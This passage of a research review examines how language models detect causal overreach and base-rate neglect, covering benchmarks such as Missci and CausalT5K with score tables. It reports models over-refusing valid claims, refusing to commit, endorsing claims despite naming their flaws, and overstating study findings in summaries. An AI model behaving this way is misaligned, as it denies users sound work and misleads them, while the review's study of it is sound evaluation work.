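Fettach and De Bie's results give some indirect evidence about how models handle omissions. The three triggers their models located worst were declinism (an average F1 of 0.06), the identifiable victim effect (0.09) and authority bias (0.10). All three depend on something the article leaves out: the past's problems, the overall statistics, or the evidence behind an expert's claim. The identifiable victim effect is especially close to base-rate neglect because, in the handbook's account, one vivid case crowds out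 the figures for the whole group. The annotators had much less trouble, and the words they marked for declinism overlapped with an F1 of 0.66, the highest of the nine triggers.

The pattern fits the idea that models are worse at detecting what is missing from a text than what is present, which would make omitted base rates hard for them to detect. But two of the three triggers appear in only six or seven articles, and illusory correlation, which also depends on missing support, scored higher at 0.18. The pattern is still a reason to test omitted base rates directly, with texts where the missing figure is known.

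## Claims compared with the scientific study they cite

A reader who has only the columnist's sentence about job coaching must judge it by its wording, but with the city's evaluation they can also check whether people chose to enrol and whether the researchers compared similar groups. Some researchers therefore give a model both a claim and the study behind it, so that it can check the claim for overreach against the study.

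Fact-checking models normally label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argues that these labels do not capture the subtle changes that science journalism makes to findings. Wright proposes identifying two texts that discuss the same finding and measuring how the information changes between them.

### A scale of claim strength

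The usual measure is a four-level scale, simplified from a longer one used in a 2014 study of press releases. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Relationship claimed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Coaching and employment were unrelated. |
| 1 | Correlational | People who enrolled in coaching were more likely to find work. |
| 2 | Conditional causal | Coaching may raise employment. |
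| 3 | Causal | Coaching raises employment. |

Suppose the city's evaluators write in their abstract that enrolment "was associated with higher employment after six months", and the press office announces that "free coaching gets people back into work". The abstract is at level 1 and the press release is at level 3, so the press release exaggerates. Writing "could get people back into work" would put the press release at level 2, a smaller exaggeration. A level 1 press release would match this abstract but would downplay a level 3 abstract.

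The comparison depends on the wording of the abstract, which may itself be wrong. If the evaluators had written that coaching "raised employment", a press release making the same claim would not count as an exaggeration, even though graduates were more likely to enrol. Researchers call the distorted presentation of results "spin", and unjustified causal language is one form of it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of clinical trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, which found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts, depending on the field. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites an experiment in which spin in the abstracts of cancer trials made clinicians and researchers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial, even though the treatment's effect on the main outcome was not statistically significant.

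### Exaggerated press releases

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, built a benchmark of 663 press releases paired with the abstracts they describe. They took the labels from two earlier studies in which experts had rated how strongly each text stated the main finding. By these labels, 144 press releases exaggerated the finding, 113 downplayed it and 406 matched it. The model received only the sentence stating the main finding from each text, so the task did not require locating the finding or reading about the study's methods.

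In one approach, the model read both sentences and chose between "exaggerates", "same" and "downplays". In the other, it rated the strength of each sentence separately, and a program compared the ratings.

The model was RoBERTa, the same small language model that later did well on LOGIC. Labelled pairs were scarce, so Wright and Augenstein turned the task into filling in a blank. They gave the model the text "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters claims are ..." and it predicted the next word. A word such as "wrong" counted as "exaggerates", and "preliminary" counted as "downplays". This let the model use what it had already learned about the meaning of those words. Their own method trained the model on two tasks at once, judging pairs and rating single sentences.

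The scores are F1 averaged over the three labels.

| Training method | Judging the pair directly | Comparing separate ratings, 200 training sentences | Comparing separate ratings, 4,500 training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Fill in the blank, one task | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Fill in the blank, both tasks | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

A program that always answered "same" would score about 0.25, so ordinary training on pairs achieved almost nothing. Comparing separate ratings worked better, but the test favours that approach. Wright and Augenstein point out that the correct answers also come from comparing two strength ratings, and that the model only needs to get the direction right.

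This also helps explain why direct causal claims were the hardest. The models failed most often when one sentence was causal and the other conditional, and they also struggled when both were causal. Suppose a model mistakes a causal press release (level 3) for a conditional one (level 2). It will still correctly conclude that the press release exaggerates if the abstract is correlational (level 1), but if the abstract is conditional (level 2), the two texts will look equally strong. Vocabulary may also matter, since correlational claims often use stock phrases such as "linked to", whereas many verbs can express a cause.

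Exaggerations of correlational findings in abstracts were among the easiest to detect. These include the classic form of causal overreach, so the average score understates how well even a small model from 2021 could recognise that form when given both sentences. The distinction between "may raise" and "raises" was harder to detect, but it is also less important to most readers.

### Causal conclusions in 81,132 studies

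Wang and Yu (2025) applied the scale to a large set of medical papers in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, an earlier version of their work about which authors use causal language. They began with 160,256 papers that the PubMed database lists as observational studies, then removed clinical trials, papers with no English full text or no separate conclusion in the abstract, and papers whose conclusion made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. Of the remaining 81,132 conclusions, 31.0% contained at least one causal sentence.

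That percentage depends on several choices. Wang and Yu merged conditional causal claims with correlational ones because earlier research had found that general readers struggle to tell them apart, so "can reduce" counted as causal but "may reduce" did not. They also excluded conclusions that claimed neither correlation nor causation. Before that exclusion, about 24% of the 104,508 conclusions were causal.

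Neither figure is a rate of causal overreach. Wang and Yu acknowledge that they did not assess how well each study's evidence supported a causal claim, and some observational studies may well support one. Authors also seem to adjust their wording somewhat to the study design. With other factors held constant, the odds of a causal conclusion were about 28% lower for cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time, and about 11% higher for follow-up studies. To measure overreach, experts would have to judge how strong a claim each study's design could support.

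Wang and Yu classified the sentences with BioBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical text, rather than with a chatbot. They trained it on 3,061 labelled sentences, and it reached an average F1 of 0.89. They write that a specially trained model still has advantages over ChatGPT for this task, but the comparisons they cite were published in 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. As with RoBERTa and GPT-4 on LOGIC, the advantage probably comes from training on the collection's own labels. Unless someone supplies the rule, a chatbot has no basis for placing "can reduce" at level 3 and "may reduce" at a different level. BioBERT also received only individual sentences without the studies behind them, so its high score shows that it can recognise causal wording, not whether that wording is justified.

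### Supplying the missing premise

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, set a task that is closer to criticising an argument. Their collection, Missci, contains 184 false health claims that misrepresent a real scientific publication. The material comes from Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. One example is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19, and the task works as follows:

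1. The model receives the false claim and an accurate premise, which is the true finding that the claim builds on. Here, the study found that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus.
2. It also receives a further fact about the study that exposes a gap in the reasoning. The researchers had experimented on cell cultures.
3. The model writes the fallacious premise, the unstated and false assumption that someone would need in order to get from the finding to the claim. Here, it is that a result in cells will also hold in people.
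4. The model names the fallacy, choosing from nine. This one is the fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

A claim can have several gaps. The study concerned an earlier coronavirus, so the claim also depends on the two viruses behaving alike. The arguments in Missci have 2.4 gaps on average.

The format suits both errors in this report. For the coaching column, the accurate premise is that people who enrolled found work more often, the fallacious premise is that the two groups would have done equally well without coaching, and the exposing fact is that graduates were more likely to enrol. For the insurance argument, the fallacious premise is that fraudulent claims are about as common as honest ones, which would make the conclusion correct, and the exposing fact is that 1% of claims are fraudulent. Stating the fallacious premise in full shows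 the writer what to check.

Missci has no label for base-rate neglect, however. A model that supplied the right premise for the insurance argument would have to give it another label, perhaps "fallacy of exclusion", which covers ignoring relevant evidence. The causal label, "causal oversimplification", covers both inferring a cause from an association and treating one cause as the only one, because the annotators often could not distinguish the two using the fact-checking articles.

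Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on 154 of the arguments, which have 363 gaps. The last row of the table is an estimate from 240 answers they checked by hand, and its ranges cover two versions of the prompt.

| | Random guessing | Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fallacy correctly, per gap | 13% | 22% | 32% |
| Named at least one fallacy correctly, per argument | 26% | 42% | 57% |
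| Wrote a premise that would bridge the gap | Not tested | 17–23% | 67–87% |

GPT-4 usually found a workable premise but often named the fallacy differently from the annotators. When Glockner and colleagues gave it the annotators' premise, it named the fallacy correctly up to 77% of the time. The low naming scores therefore understate how well GPT-4 could explain what was wrong, as did the naming scores on Hong and colleagues' list of 232 fallacies. The annotators agreed only moderately on the names (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52).

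Some of the mismatches may also be fair criticisms. One example is about fluoride in toothpaste and the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain. The annotators' premise generalised from elderly people to everyone, while a model wrote that the fluoride in the gland comes from toothpaste. Glockner and colleagues counted this as different reasoning from the annotators', but it is a causal assumption that also needs evidence.

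The task is still easier than reviewing a real argument because the prompt identifies the argument as fallacious and includes the one fact that exposes the gap. The scores therefore measure explanation more than detection.

### Reading the study itself

The facts Missci uses to expose flawed arguments are short paraphrases from articles explaining why each claim was wrong. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces these paraphrases with passages from the publications the claims cite. The resulting dataset, MissciPlus, covers 114 of Missci's arguments.

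Given a whole publication, a model has to find the starting passage that the claim builds on, find the passages that undermine the claim, and then write the fallacious premise. The researchers tested each step separately. GPT-4 chose a correct starting passage from a short list 74% of the time. The best method for finding undermining passages ranked a correct one first for 65% of arguments. It looked for text similar to the claim and its starting passage, and the researchers doubt that it identified why the undermining passages were a problem.

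For the last step, the models received the correct passages. With the best prompt in each case, GPT-4 Turbo supplied at least one of the annotators' fallacies for 62% of arguments when it read the paraphrases and 50% when it read the original passages. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether the fallacies matched, and it was right about 80% of the time in testing.

The annotators could not link 28% of the exposing facts to any passage in the cited study, and nearly half of those facts concerned something the study had not done. For example, a study of masks had no group of people who went without them. A missing comparison group is a basic reason to doubt a causal claim, but a paper may never mention it, so noticing the problem requires knowing what a sound design would have included. Missing base rates are hard to notice for the same reason.

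Glockner and colleagues also tested four small fact-checking models on the false claims. Three of the models could answer "not enough information". When the evidence was a passage linked to causal oversimplification, these three refuted the claim only 10% to 19% of the time and called it supported 20% to 37% of the time. They most often answered "not enough information", which is a reasonable response to an association presented as proof of a cause. The fourth model could only support or refute, and it supported the claim 65% of the time.

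The table shows a more worrying result for the larger models, which judged whether claims were true, first from memory and then with relevant passages from the study. It lists how often each model answered "true" for the false claims in MissciPlus and for 100 correct claims from two other collections.

| | False claims, from memory | False claims, with passages | Correct claims, from memory | Correct claims, with passages |
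|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 24% | 30% | 59% |
| Llama 3 | 8% | 44% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 50% | 55% |

Access to the source made every model more likely to accept a claim that misrepresented it. The low acceptance rates when models answered from memory probably don't reflect good reasoning, because fact-checkers had already publicly debunked these claims and the models may have learned the verdicts during training. The passages also increased acceptance of correct claims, so part of the effect could be a general tendency to accept any claim presented with evidence. For GPT-4, though, acceptance rose by 24 points for false claims and only 5 for correct ones. A writer therefore cannot assume that attaching the study will make a model's criticism more reliable.

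Asking models to identify fallacies produced the opposite problem. Glockner and colleagues gave three models a prompt that let them answer that there was no fallacy.

| | Reported a fallacy in false claims | Reported a fallacy in correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 92% |

If half of all claims were false, a fallacy report from Llama 3 would raise the chance that a claim was false from 50% to about 53%. The other two models' reports would provide no useful information. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the correct claims came from different collections and had only one passage each. The prompt also described a list of fallacies, which may have encouraged the models to find one. All three models are now several generations old, and a later section covers false alarms in newer ones.

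### When the model summarises the study

Few researchers have tested whether current models can judge if a study's design supports its causal wording. Zadrozny (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models*, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can explain and criticise analyses of the causal relationships in a text. This skill is relevant, but a model can identify what a text presents as a cause without checking the evidence for it.

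*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for answers about correlational evidence. Under this standard, a cautious answer does three things that a claim-strength label does not. It states that the evidence is insufficient to establish a cause, names a specific obstacle such as confounding, and proposes a further check.

There is better evidence on what models do when they restate findings themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

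- It drops the quantity or group, so that a result about some participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment helped" becomes "the treatment helps".
- It turns a description into a recommendation, so that "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

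Only the last of these is close to causal overreach, since recommending a treatment usually means assuming that it causes the benefit. Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure causal wording directly, and the most common change was dropping a quantity.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these types, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek also broadened conclusions often, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though the newest in the study date from early 2025.

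Across the models, a prompt to avoid inaccuracies increased the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90%. With ChatGPT-4o, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80. Setting the models to produce their least random output reduced the odds by 76%, but people who use a chatbot's website usually can't change that setting.

Human experts summarized the full articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a medical digest, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

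Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not assess whether the evidence could support a wider claim, so some broader conclusions, such as a present-tense summary of a strong trial, might be justified. But someone who has asked only for a summary would expect it to keep the original's limits. A model's summary can also be a poor standard for checking a draft, because it may already overstate the study. Comparing the draft with the study itself avoids that problem.

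### Arguments that cite no single study

Most public arguments don't rest on a single publication. A policy memo might combine two studies, an official statistic and some general knowledge, but cite only one of them. Missci excludes claims that draw on several publications, and Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that checking a claim in practice requires other sources and expert advice. Comparing a claim with only one source can also wrongly flag it as unsupported when its support comes from several studies combined.

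This design suits base-rate neglect even less, because the cited source often doesn't include the base rate. A technical report on the insurer's fraud tool would give the 90% and the 5%, which describe the tool. The base rate of 1% describes the insurer's customers and would be in its claims records. A model that compared the argument with the report would confirm both figures, but to identify the error it would also have to detect that the base rate is missing from both texts.

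## Constructed cases with a known base-rate or causal error

Researchers can test whether a model notices a missing fact by using constructed cases, which are arguments they write themselves. They decide in advance what, if anything, is wrong with each argument, so the correct verdict doesn't depend on annotators agreeing about somebody else's prose. They can also write sound arguments to go with the flawed ones.

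*CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind with 5,147 cases. Like Hong and colleagues' FALLACIES, it includes both base-rate neglect and causal errors. But its cases are short stories instead of single steps of reasoning, and in many the model is supposed to say what information is missing.

### What the benchmark contains

Each case has a scenario, a causal claim about it, the correct verdict and an explanation. The scenarios come from ten fields, including medicine, economics, law and sport. Geng and colleagues sort the cases into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The example claims here are invented.

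| Level | What the model has to do | Example claim | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Decide whether the evidence justifies a causal claim | Coaching raised employment in the city. | 688 |
| 2. Intervention | Explain why a claim about the effect of an action doesn't follow, and what is missing | Compulsory coaching would raise employment. | 3,218 |
| 3. Counterfactual | Judge a claim about what would have happened otherwise | Without coaching, Ana would still be unemployed. | 1,241 |

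Another table in the same paper splits the 5,147 cases slightly differently, into 741, 3,117 and 1,289.

Level 1 has ten types of flawed case:

| Type | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Selection bias | Drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative sample |
| Survivorship bias | Looking only at the successes |
| Healthy user bias | Ignoring that people chose the treatment themselves, and may be healthier for other reasons |
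| Regression to the mean | Crediting a treatment when extreme values would have become more ordinary anyway |
| Ecological fallacy | Applying a pattern among groups to individuals |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring how common something is to begin with |
| Confounding | Missing a common cause |
| Simpson's paradox | Trusting an overall pattern that reverses within subgroups |
| Reverse causation | Mistaking the effect for the cause |
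| *Post hoc* reasoning | Inferring a cause from sequence alone |

Geng and colleagues illustrate survivorship bias with a company that advertises a mutual fund as having beaten the market for ten years. The company launched 20 funds a decade ago and now markets only this one.

Level 1 also has eight types of valid case, each based on a design that can support a causal claim. The examples are again invented and apply each design to the city's job coaching.

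| Valid design | How it could work for job coaching |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign residents to coaching at random. |
| Natural experiment | A flood closes the coaching centre in one district but not in a similar one. |
| Lottery | The city has too few places and draws names from the applicants. |
| Ablation study | The city drops interview practice from the course and keeps everything else the same. |
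| Mechanism and dose | Coaching improves applications in a way that employers notice, and more sessions bring more job offers. |
| Instrumental variable | The city sends invitations at random, and an invitation affects employment only by getting people to enrol. |
| Difference-in-differences | Employment rises more than in a neighbouring city that had followed the same trend. |
| Regression discontinuity | Only people under 25 qualify, so researchers compare 24-year-olds with 25-year-olds. |

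Several of these designs support a causal claim only if an assumption holds. The comparison with the neighbouring city, for example, fails if a factory opened in one of the two cities that year. A valid case has to make clear that the assumption holds, because otherwise a model may be right to object.

### A flawed case and a valid one

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested five models on CausalT3, a subset of 454 cases. In one flawed case, a hospital reports that patients who receive Drug X die more often than patients who don't. Doctors typically give Drug X to the sickest patients when other treatments have failed. The claim is that Drug X causes higher mortality.

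The correct verdict is no, because severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies. Some invented numbers show how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose the drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% among severe patients and from 5% to 4% among mild ones. Suppose also that 90% of the patients who receive it are severe, compared with 10% of the others. Then the death rates are:

with the drug: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 4% = 36.4%

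without the drug: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%

Patients on the drug die almost four times as often, even though it helps both groups. These numbers also make the case an example of Simpson's paradox, so a model could correctly give either label.

In a much simpler valid case, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat, and the sulphur ignites. The claim is that striking the match caused it to light, and the correct answer is yes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered no, calling the claim an oversimplification because the match also needed oxygen, the right chemicals and no wind.

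The facts in Haiku's answer are correct, but none of them counts against the claim. Calling something a cause doesn't usually mean it was the only condition. Anyone applying Haiku's standard would reject the result of a perfect randomised trial of coaching, since coaching can only get people into work if there are vacancies.

### The standard for a good refusal

At level 2, Geng and colleagues expect more than a correct verdict. A good answer has to do three things:

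- name the threat to the conclusion, such as confounding;
- ask for the specific missing information that would settle the matter;
- decline to endorse the claim.

According to the instructions for the students who reviewed the cases, the answer should also explain what would follow from each possible reply to the question. An answer about the insurance argument might say that the argument neglects the base rate and ask what share of all claims are fraudulent. It could then explain that the writer can't conclude "almost certainly fraud" without knowing this share, because the conclusion holds if about half of claims are fraudulent but not if 1% are.

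Reviewers had to rewrite any model answer that only said "more research is needed", because that response identifies no threat, requests nothing specific, and could apply to any argument. The question also has to be answerable in principle, and its possible answers have to lead to opposite conclusions. "Is there a confounder?" is too vague, so the instructions suggest asking something like whether the patients' exercise habits began before or after their diagnosis.

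This is a good standard for criticizing any draft, and it is stricter than the one in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, which doesn't require a question whose answer would decide the verdict. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Chang report how often models meet this standard. In Chang's basic level 2 test, the model answers "valid" or "flawed" and then explains why, but only the one-word answer counts toward accuracy.

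### Rejecting valid claims

Both papers report two scores where most benchmarks report one. "Safety" is the share of flawed claims that a model rejects, which is the detection rate. "Utility" is the share of valid claims that it accepts, so subtracting it from 100% gives the false-alarm rate. These are Chang's results at level 1, from prompts that put no pressure on the model:

| | Flawed claims rejected ("Safety") | Valid claims accepted ("Utility") |
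|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 100% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 40% |

Chang identifies the Sonnet model as version 3.5, while Geng and colleagues print the same scores under Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The flawed claims at this level were easy, and even GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, rejected all of them. The models differed in how they treated valid claims. Haiku rejected nearly all the flawed claims, but it also rejected 60% of the valid ones, more than it would have by guessing at random. The average of its two scores, 68%, would obscure the gap between them.

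Suppose an editor uses each model to check 1,000 causal claims, 200 of which are flawed. At these rates, Haiku would reject 192 of the flawed claims and 480 of the 800 valid ones, so only 29% of its rejections would be correct. GPT-5.2 would reject all 200 flawed claims and 80 valid ones, so 71% of its rejections would be correct.

The test has only 50 valid claims, so the estimates are imprecise. Chang's 95% confidence interval for Haiku's acceptance rate on these claims runs from 26% to 55%, and Sonnet's runs from 45% to 74%. The gap between Haiku and GPT-4-Turbo is too large to be chance, but the gap between the two Claude models could be due to chance. The counts also don't match, since the results use 50 valid and 50 flawed claims, while Chang's breakdown of the 454 cases lists only 50 in total at level 1.

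Chang suggests that safety training may teach models to refuse as a habit, but acknowledges that the experiments can't establish this. Haiku's problem was poor discrimination as well as excessive caution. It rejected most of the valid claims at level 1, but it also accepted nearly a fifth of the flawed claims at level 2, where it scored 81.6%. Geng and colleagues state that every level 2 case has the answer "no", so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

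### Scores that depend on the prompt and the sample

Level 2 makes up more than 60% of the benchmark and contains no valid claims, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports a larger test on 1,360 similar cases, in which the answer suggested by a simple correlation is always wrong. The table compares this test with Chang's 304 level 2 cases.

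| | Correct, 304 cases | Correct, 1,360 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 82.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo does ten points better than GPT-5.2 on the first test and nine points worse on the second. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B made errors on 15.1% of the 1,360 cases, but only 3.8% of 1,101 cases in a re-run with updated prompts. The ranking of models therefore means little here. It is safer to conclude that good models from 2024 and 2025 usually rejected these flawed claims when asked directly, and that their successors are unlikely to be worse.

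### When a model won't commit

At level 3, a model can judge a claim valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means that the scenario doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. Chang calls this a scaling paradox, in which a more capable model does worse because it is too uncertain to commit to a verdict.

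Chang lists GPT-5.2, which scored low, as an example of a model that accepts invalid claims, but it can't have accepted many because it answered "it depends" 92% of the time. Elsewhere, the benchmark gives credit for withholding endorsement in this way.

The sample is also smaller than the 100 that Chang used to calculate the confidence intervals. If both figures describe the same 100 answers, GPT-5.2 gave at most eight definite verdicts, so its 20% could be at most 8 out of 40 invalid claims. The difference between 20% and 75% would be large even with 40 claims, so the two models probably did behave differently.

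It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 behaved worse, because the answer key is inconsistent. In one case, Alice presses a button, a light turns on, and the claim is that the light would not have turned on if she hadn't pressed it. The correct answer is "conditional", because the scenario doesn't say whether anything else could have turned on the light. In another case, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the claim has the same form. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" and gave the same reason, that something else might have triggered the beep. Chang concedes that this is technically true but counts the answer as a failure, because people would normally assume the button caused the beep.

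Both standards are defensible, but a model can't meet both at once, so it needs to know which one applies. Editors face a similar choice, since someone checking a legal argument about liability may want every alternative cause listed, while the author of an opinion piece would find that exhausting.

### Naming the flaw and endorsing the claim anyway

A model can also identify a flaw and then ignore it. Chang observed answers in which the model correctly identified severity as a confounder in its reasoning but still gave "valid" as its final verdict. This happened particularly when the user argued for the wrong conclusion. A later section covers this problem and Chang's audit procedure for resisting it.

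Geng and colleagues call this dissonance and report how common it is in 1,000 level 2 cases, using figures from an earlier auditing study. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Detected the flaw | Detected it but didn't correct the verdict | Share of detected flaws left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 51.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 51.0% | 62% |
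| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 55.2% | 63% |

Geng and colleagues define dissonance as the share of detected flaws that models fail to act on, and conclude that it is about half. But they also subtract dissonance from detection, which makes sense only if both are shares of all cases. If they are, the models failed to act on between 54% and 66% of the flaws they detected.

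The subtraction also led to a mistake about Llama. Geng and colleagues report that Llama has the widest gap, at 41.7 points, and that it detects the flaw without correcting its verdict more often than any other model. But if dissonance is a share of all cases, 41.7% is the share in which Llama both detected the flaw and corrected its verdict, which would make it the best of the five models.

A more serious reason to doubt the figures is that Chang and Geng report that Llama, without pressure, judged 96.2% of cases correctly on what appears to be the same set of 1,000. A model that accurate can't have recognised a flaw and still endorsed the claim in half of the cases. The dissonance figures must therefore come from different prompts or count something other than a wrong final verdict, and Geng and colleagues don't explain which. Models clearly do sometimes name a flaw and endorse the claim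 anyway, but these figures don't support "about half" as the rate for ordinary use.

Chang and Geng also tested what makes a model correct a wrong verdict. They tried three replies on cases the model had misjudged, 782 for GPT-4-Turbo and 369 for GPT-5.2. The first reply only questioned the answer. The second criticised the reasoning in causal terms, such as by naming a confounder the model had ignored. The third was equally long and detailed but used no causal vocabulary.

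| Verdicts corrected after | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the answer only | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| Detailed criticism in causal terms | 58.7% | 69.9% |
| Detailed criticism without causal terms | 52.8% | 74.5% |

Detailed criticism helped both models, so many of the original errors were probably not due to a lack of knowledge. Criticism that used causal vocabulary helped GPT-4-Turbo slightly more, but for GPT-5.2 the difference between the two kinds of criticism could be due to chance.

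The researchers challenged only wrong verdicts, but a writer who asks for a critique doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. A separate experiment was more realistic in one respect, because a second model criticized the first model's reasoning without seeing the correct answer, and its criticism didn't label the verdict as wrong. GPT-4-Turbo then corrected 55.9% of its errors, and neither it nor GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct verdict in about 300 tests. This suggests that having a second model review the first one's critique could be useful, although the cases tested each had a single clear claim.

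The exact figures vary between experiments. In two others, GPT-4-Turbo corrected 31% and 53% of 170 of its errors after a simple challenge, compared with 5.2% here.

### No separate result for base-rate neglect

Geng and colleagues argue that labelling each type of flaw lets researchers see why a model fails. But neither they nor Chang reports scores for any of the ten types, including base-rate neglect. As with FALLACIES, the published results therefore don't show how well models detect this error.

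Base-rate cases make up 5% of CausalT3, or about 23 of its 454 cases. Four of the five models rejected every flawed claim at level 1, including any base-rate cases. But Chang doesn't say how many of those claims were base-rate cases, and a correct rejection doesn't show that the model noticed the base rate.

The cases are public, so anyone could run a model on them and calculate the missing score. The score would be imprecise because Geng and colleagues aimed for only about 28 level 1 cases of each type. If a model got 14 of 28 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

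For causal errors, the closest thing to a breakdown is Chang and Geng's analysis of the errors that models refused to correct in another set of level 2 cases. They classify 33% as confounding, 31% as answering a question about an intervention with only an association, and 16% as empty verification. These categories mix types of case with types of bad reasoning. We also can't conclude that confounding was harder than anything else without knowing how many cases of each type the models saw.

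It isn't clear that the base-rate cases resemble the insurance argument either. Every case in CausalT5K includes a causal claim, and the insurance writer makes none. Chang prints no example case about a base rate, so it is hard to tell how the case writers combined base rates with causal claims.

### How the cases differ from real arguments

About 120 students wrote roughly 920 initial cases. Language models then expanded the collection to 7,609 candidates by changing the setting and characters of a case while keeping its causal structure. Removing near-duplicates left 6,151. A core team of 40 students, most of them from graduate programmes, reviewed these, and the 5,147 with the highest quality scores became the benchmark.

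This process makes the answers more reliable but probably also makes the test easier. During the expansion, a case went to human review only if two language models agreed on the correct verdict. That rule removes confusing cases, along with cases that are clear to an expert but hard for a model. Many cases also share a structure, so the 5,147 cases contain far fewer independent tests of reasoning.

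Some of the cases' answers are probably still wrong. In the final phase, the reviewers rated 94% of cases as structurally correct. GPT-5.2 misjudged only 3.7% of the 1,360 cases in the larger test, and faults in the cases could explain some of those misjudgments.

The prompts for these cases also give a model a lot of help. Each one presents a single claim and asks whether the reasoning is valid, whereas a real memo might contain 20 claims, most of them sound, with the important one in a subordinate clause. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's environment and climate cases to study a different question, with a prompt that gave even more help. It listed each scenario's confounders and told the model to consider alternative explanations, so the model could object to the claim without having to find the confounder.

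The most important rule for base-rate neglect is that every scenario must include everything needed to judge the claim. Geng and colleagues set this rule because they wanted to test reasoning without testing outside knowledge. In the drug case, the sentence about the sickest patients reveals the confounder. A hospital's press release would probably omit that sentence, so readers would have to think of the confounder themselves.

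As with FALLACIES, a self-contained version of the insurance argument would normally include the base rate. The level 2 format could test the omission instead, because the missing fact can be the answer. A case writer could leave out the 1% and give credit only if the model's answer identifies the share of all claims that are fraudulent as the missing fact. A matching sound case would leave out the same figure but conclude only that flagged claims deserve a second look. To handle both cases correctly, a model would have to object only to the first, which requires identifying when the missing figure matters rather than requesting it by rote.

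## Models' own base-rate and causal judgements

Researchers have often given models base-rate problems to solve. A good score doesn't necessarily mean that a model will catch base-rate neglect in other people's writing, because solving a problem and noticing an omission are different abilities. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly might still find nothing wrong with the insurance argument.

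### What a textbook problem gives away

Suppose a teacher turns the insurance argument into an exercise that gives the 1% base rate along with the tool's 90% and 5%, then asks for the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent. Exercises seldom include useless figures, so the 1% presumably matters, and the solver only has to do the arithmetic.

To object to the writer's version, a reader has to recognise that "almost certainly fraud" is a claim about a probability and that the 90% and 5% can't settle it. The reader then has to think of the share of all claims that are fraudulent and have some idea whether it is small. Someone who knows that fraud is rare could raise the objection without being able to calculate the 15%, but a model with flawless arithmetic could miss it because the writer's version has no question prompting a calculation.

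Failure on these exercises is therefore more informative than success, because a model that doesn't use a base rate given in its prompt seems unlikely to identify a missing one.

### The mammography problem in 2023

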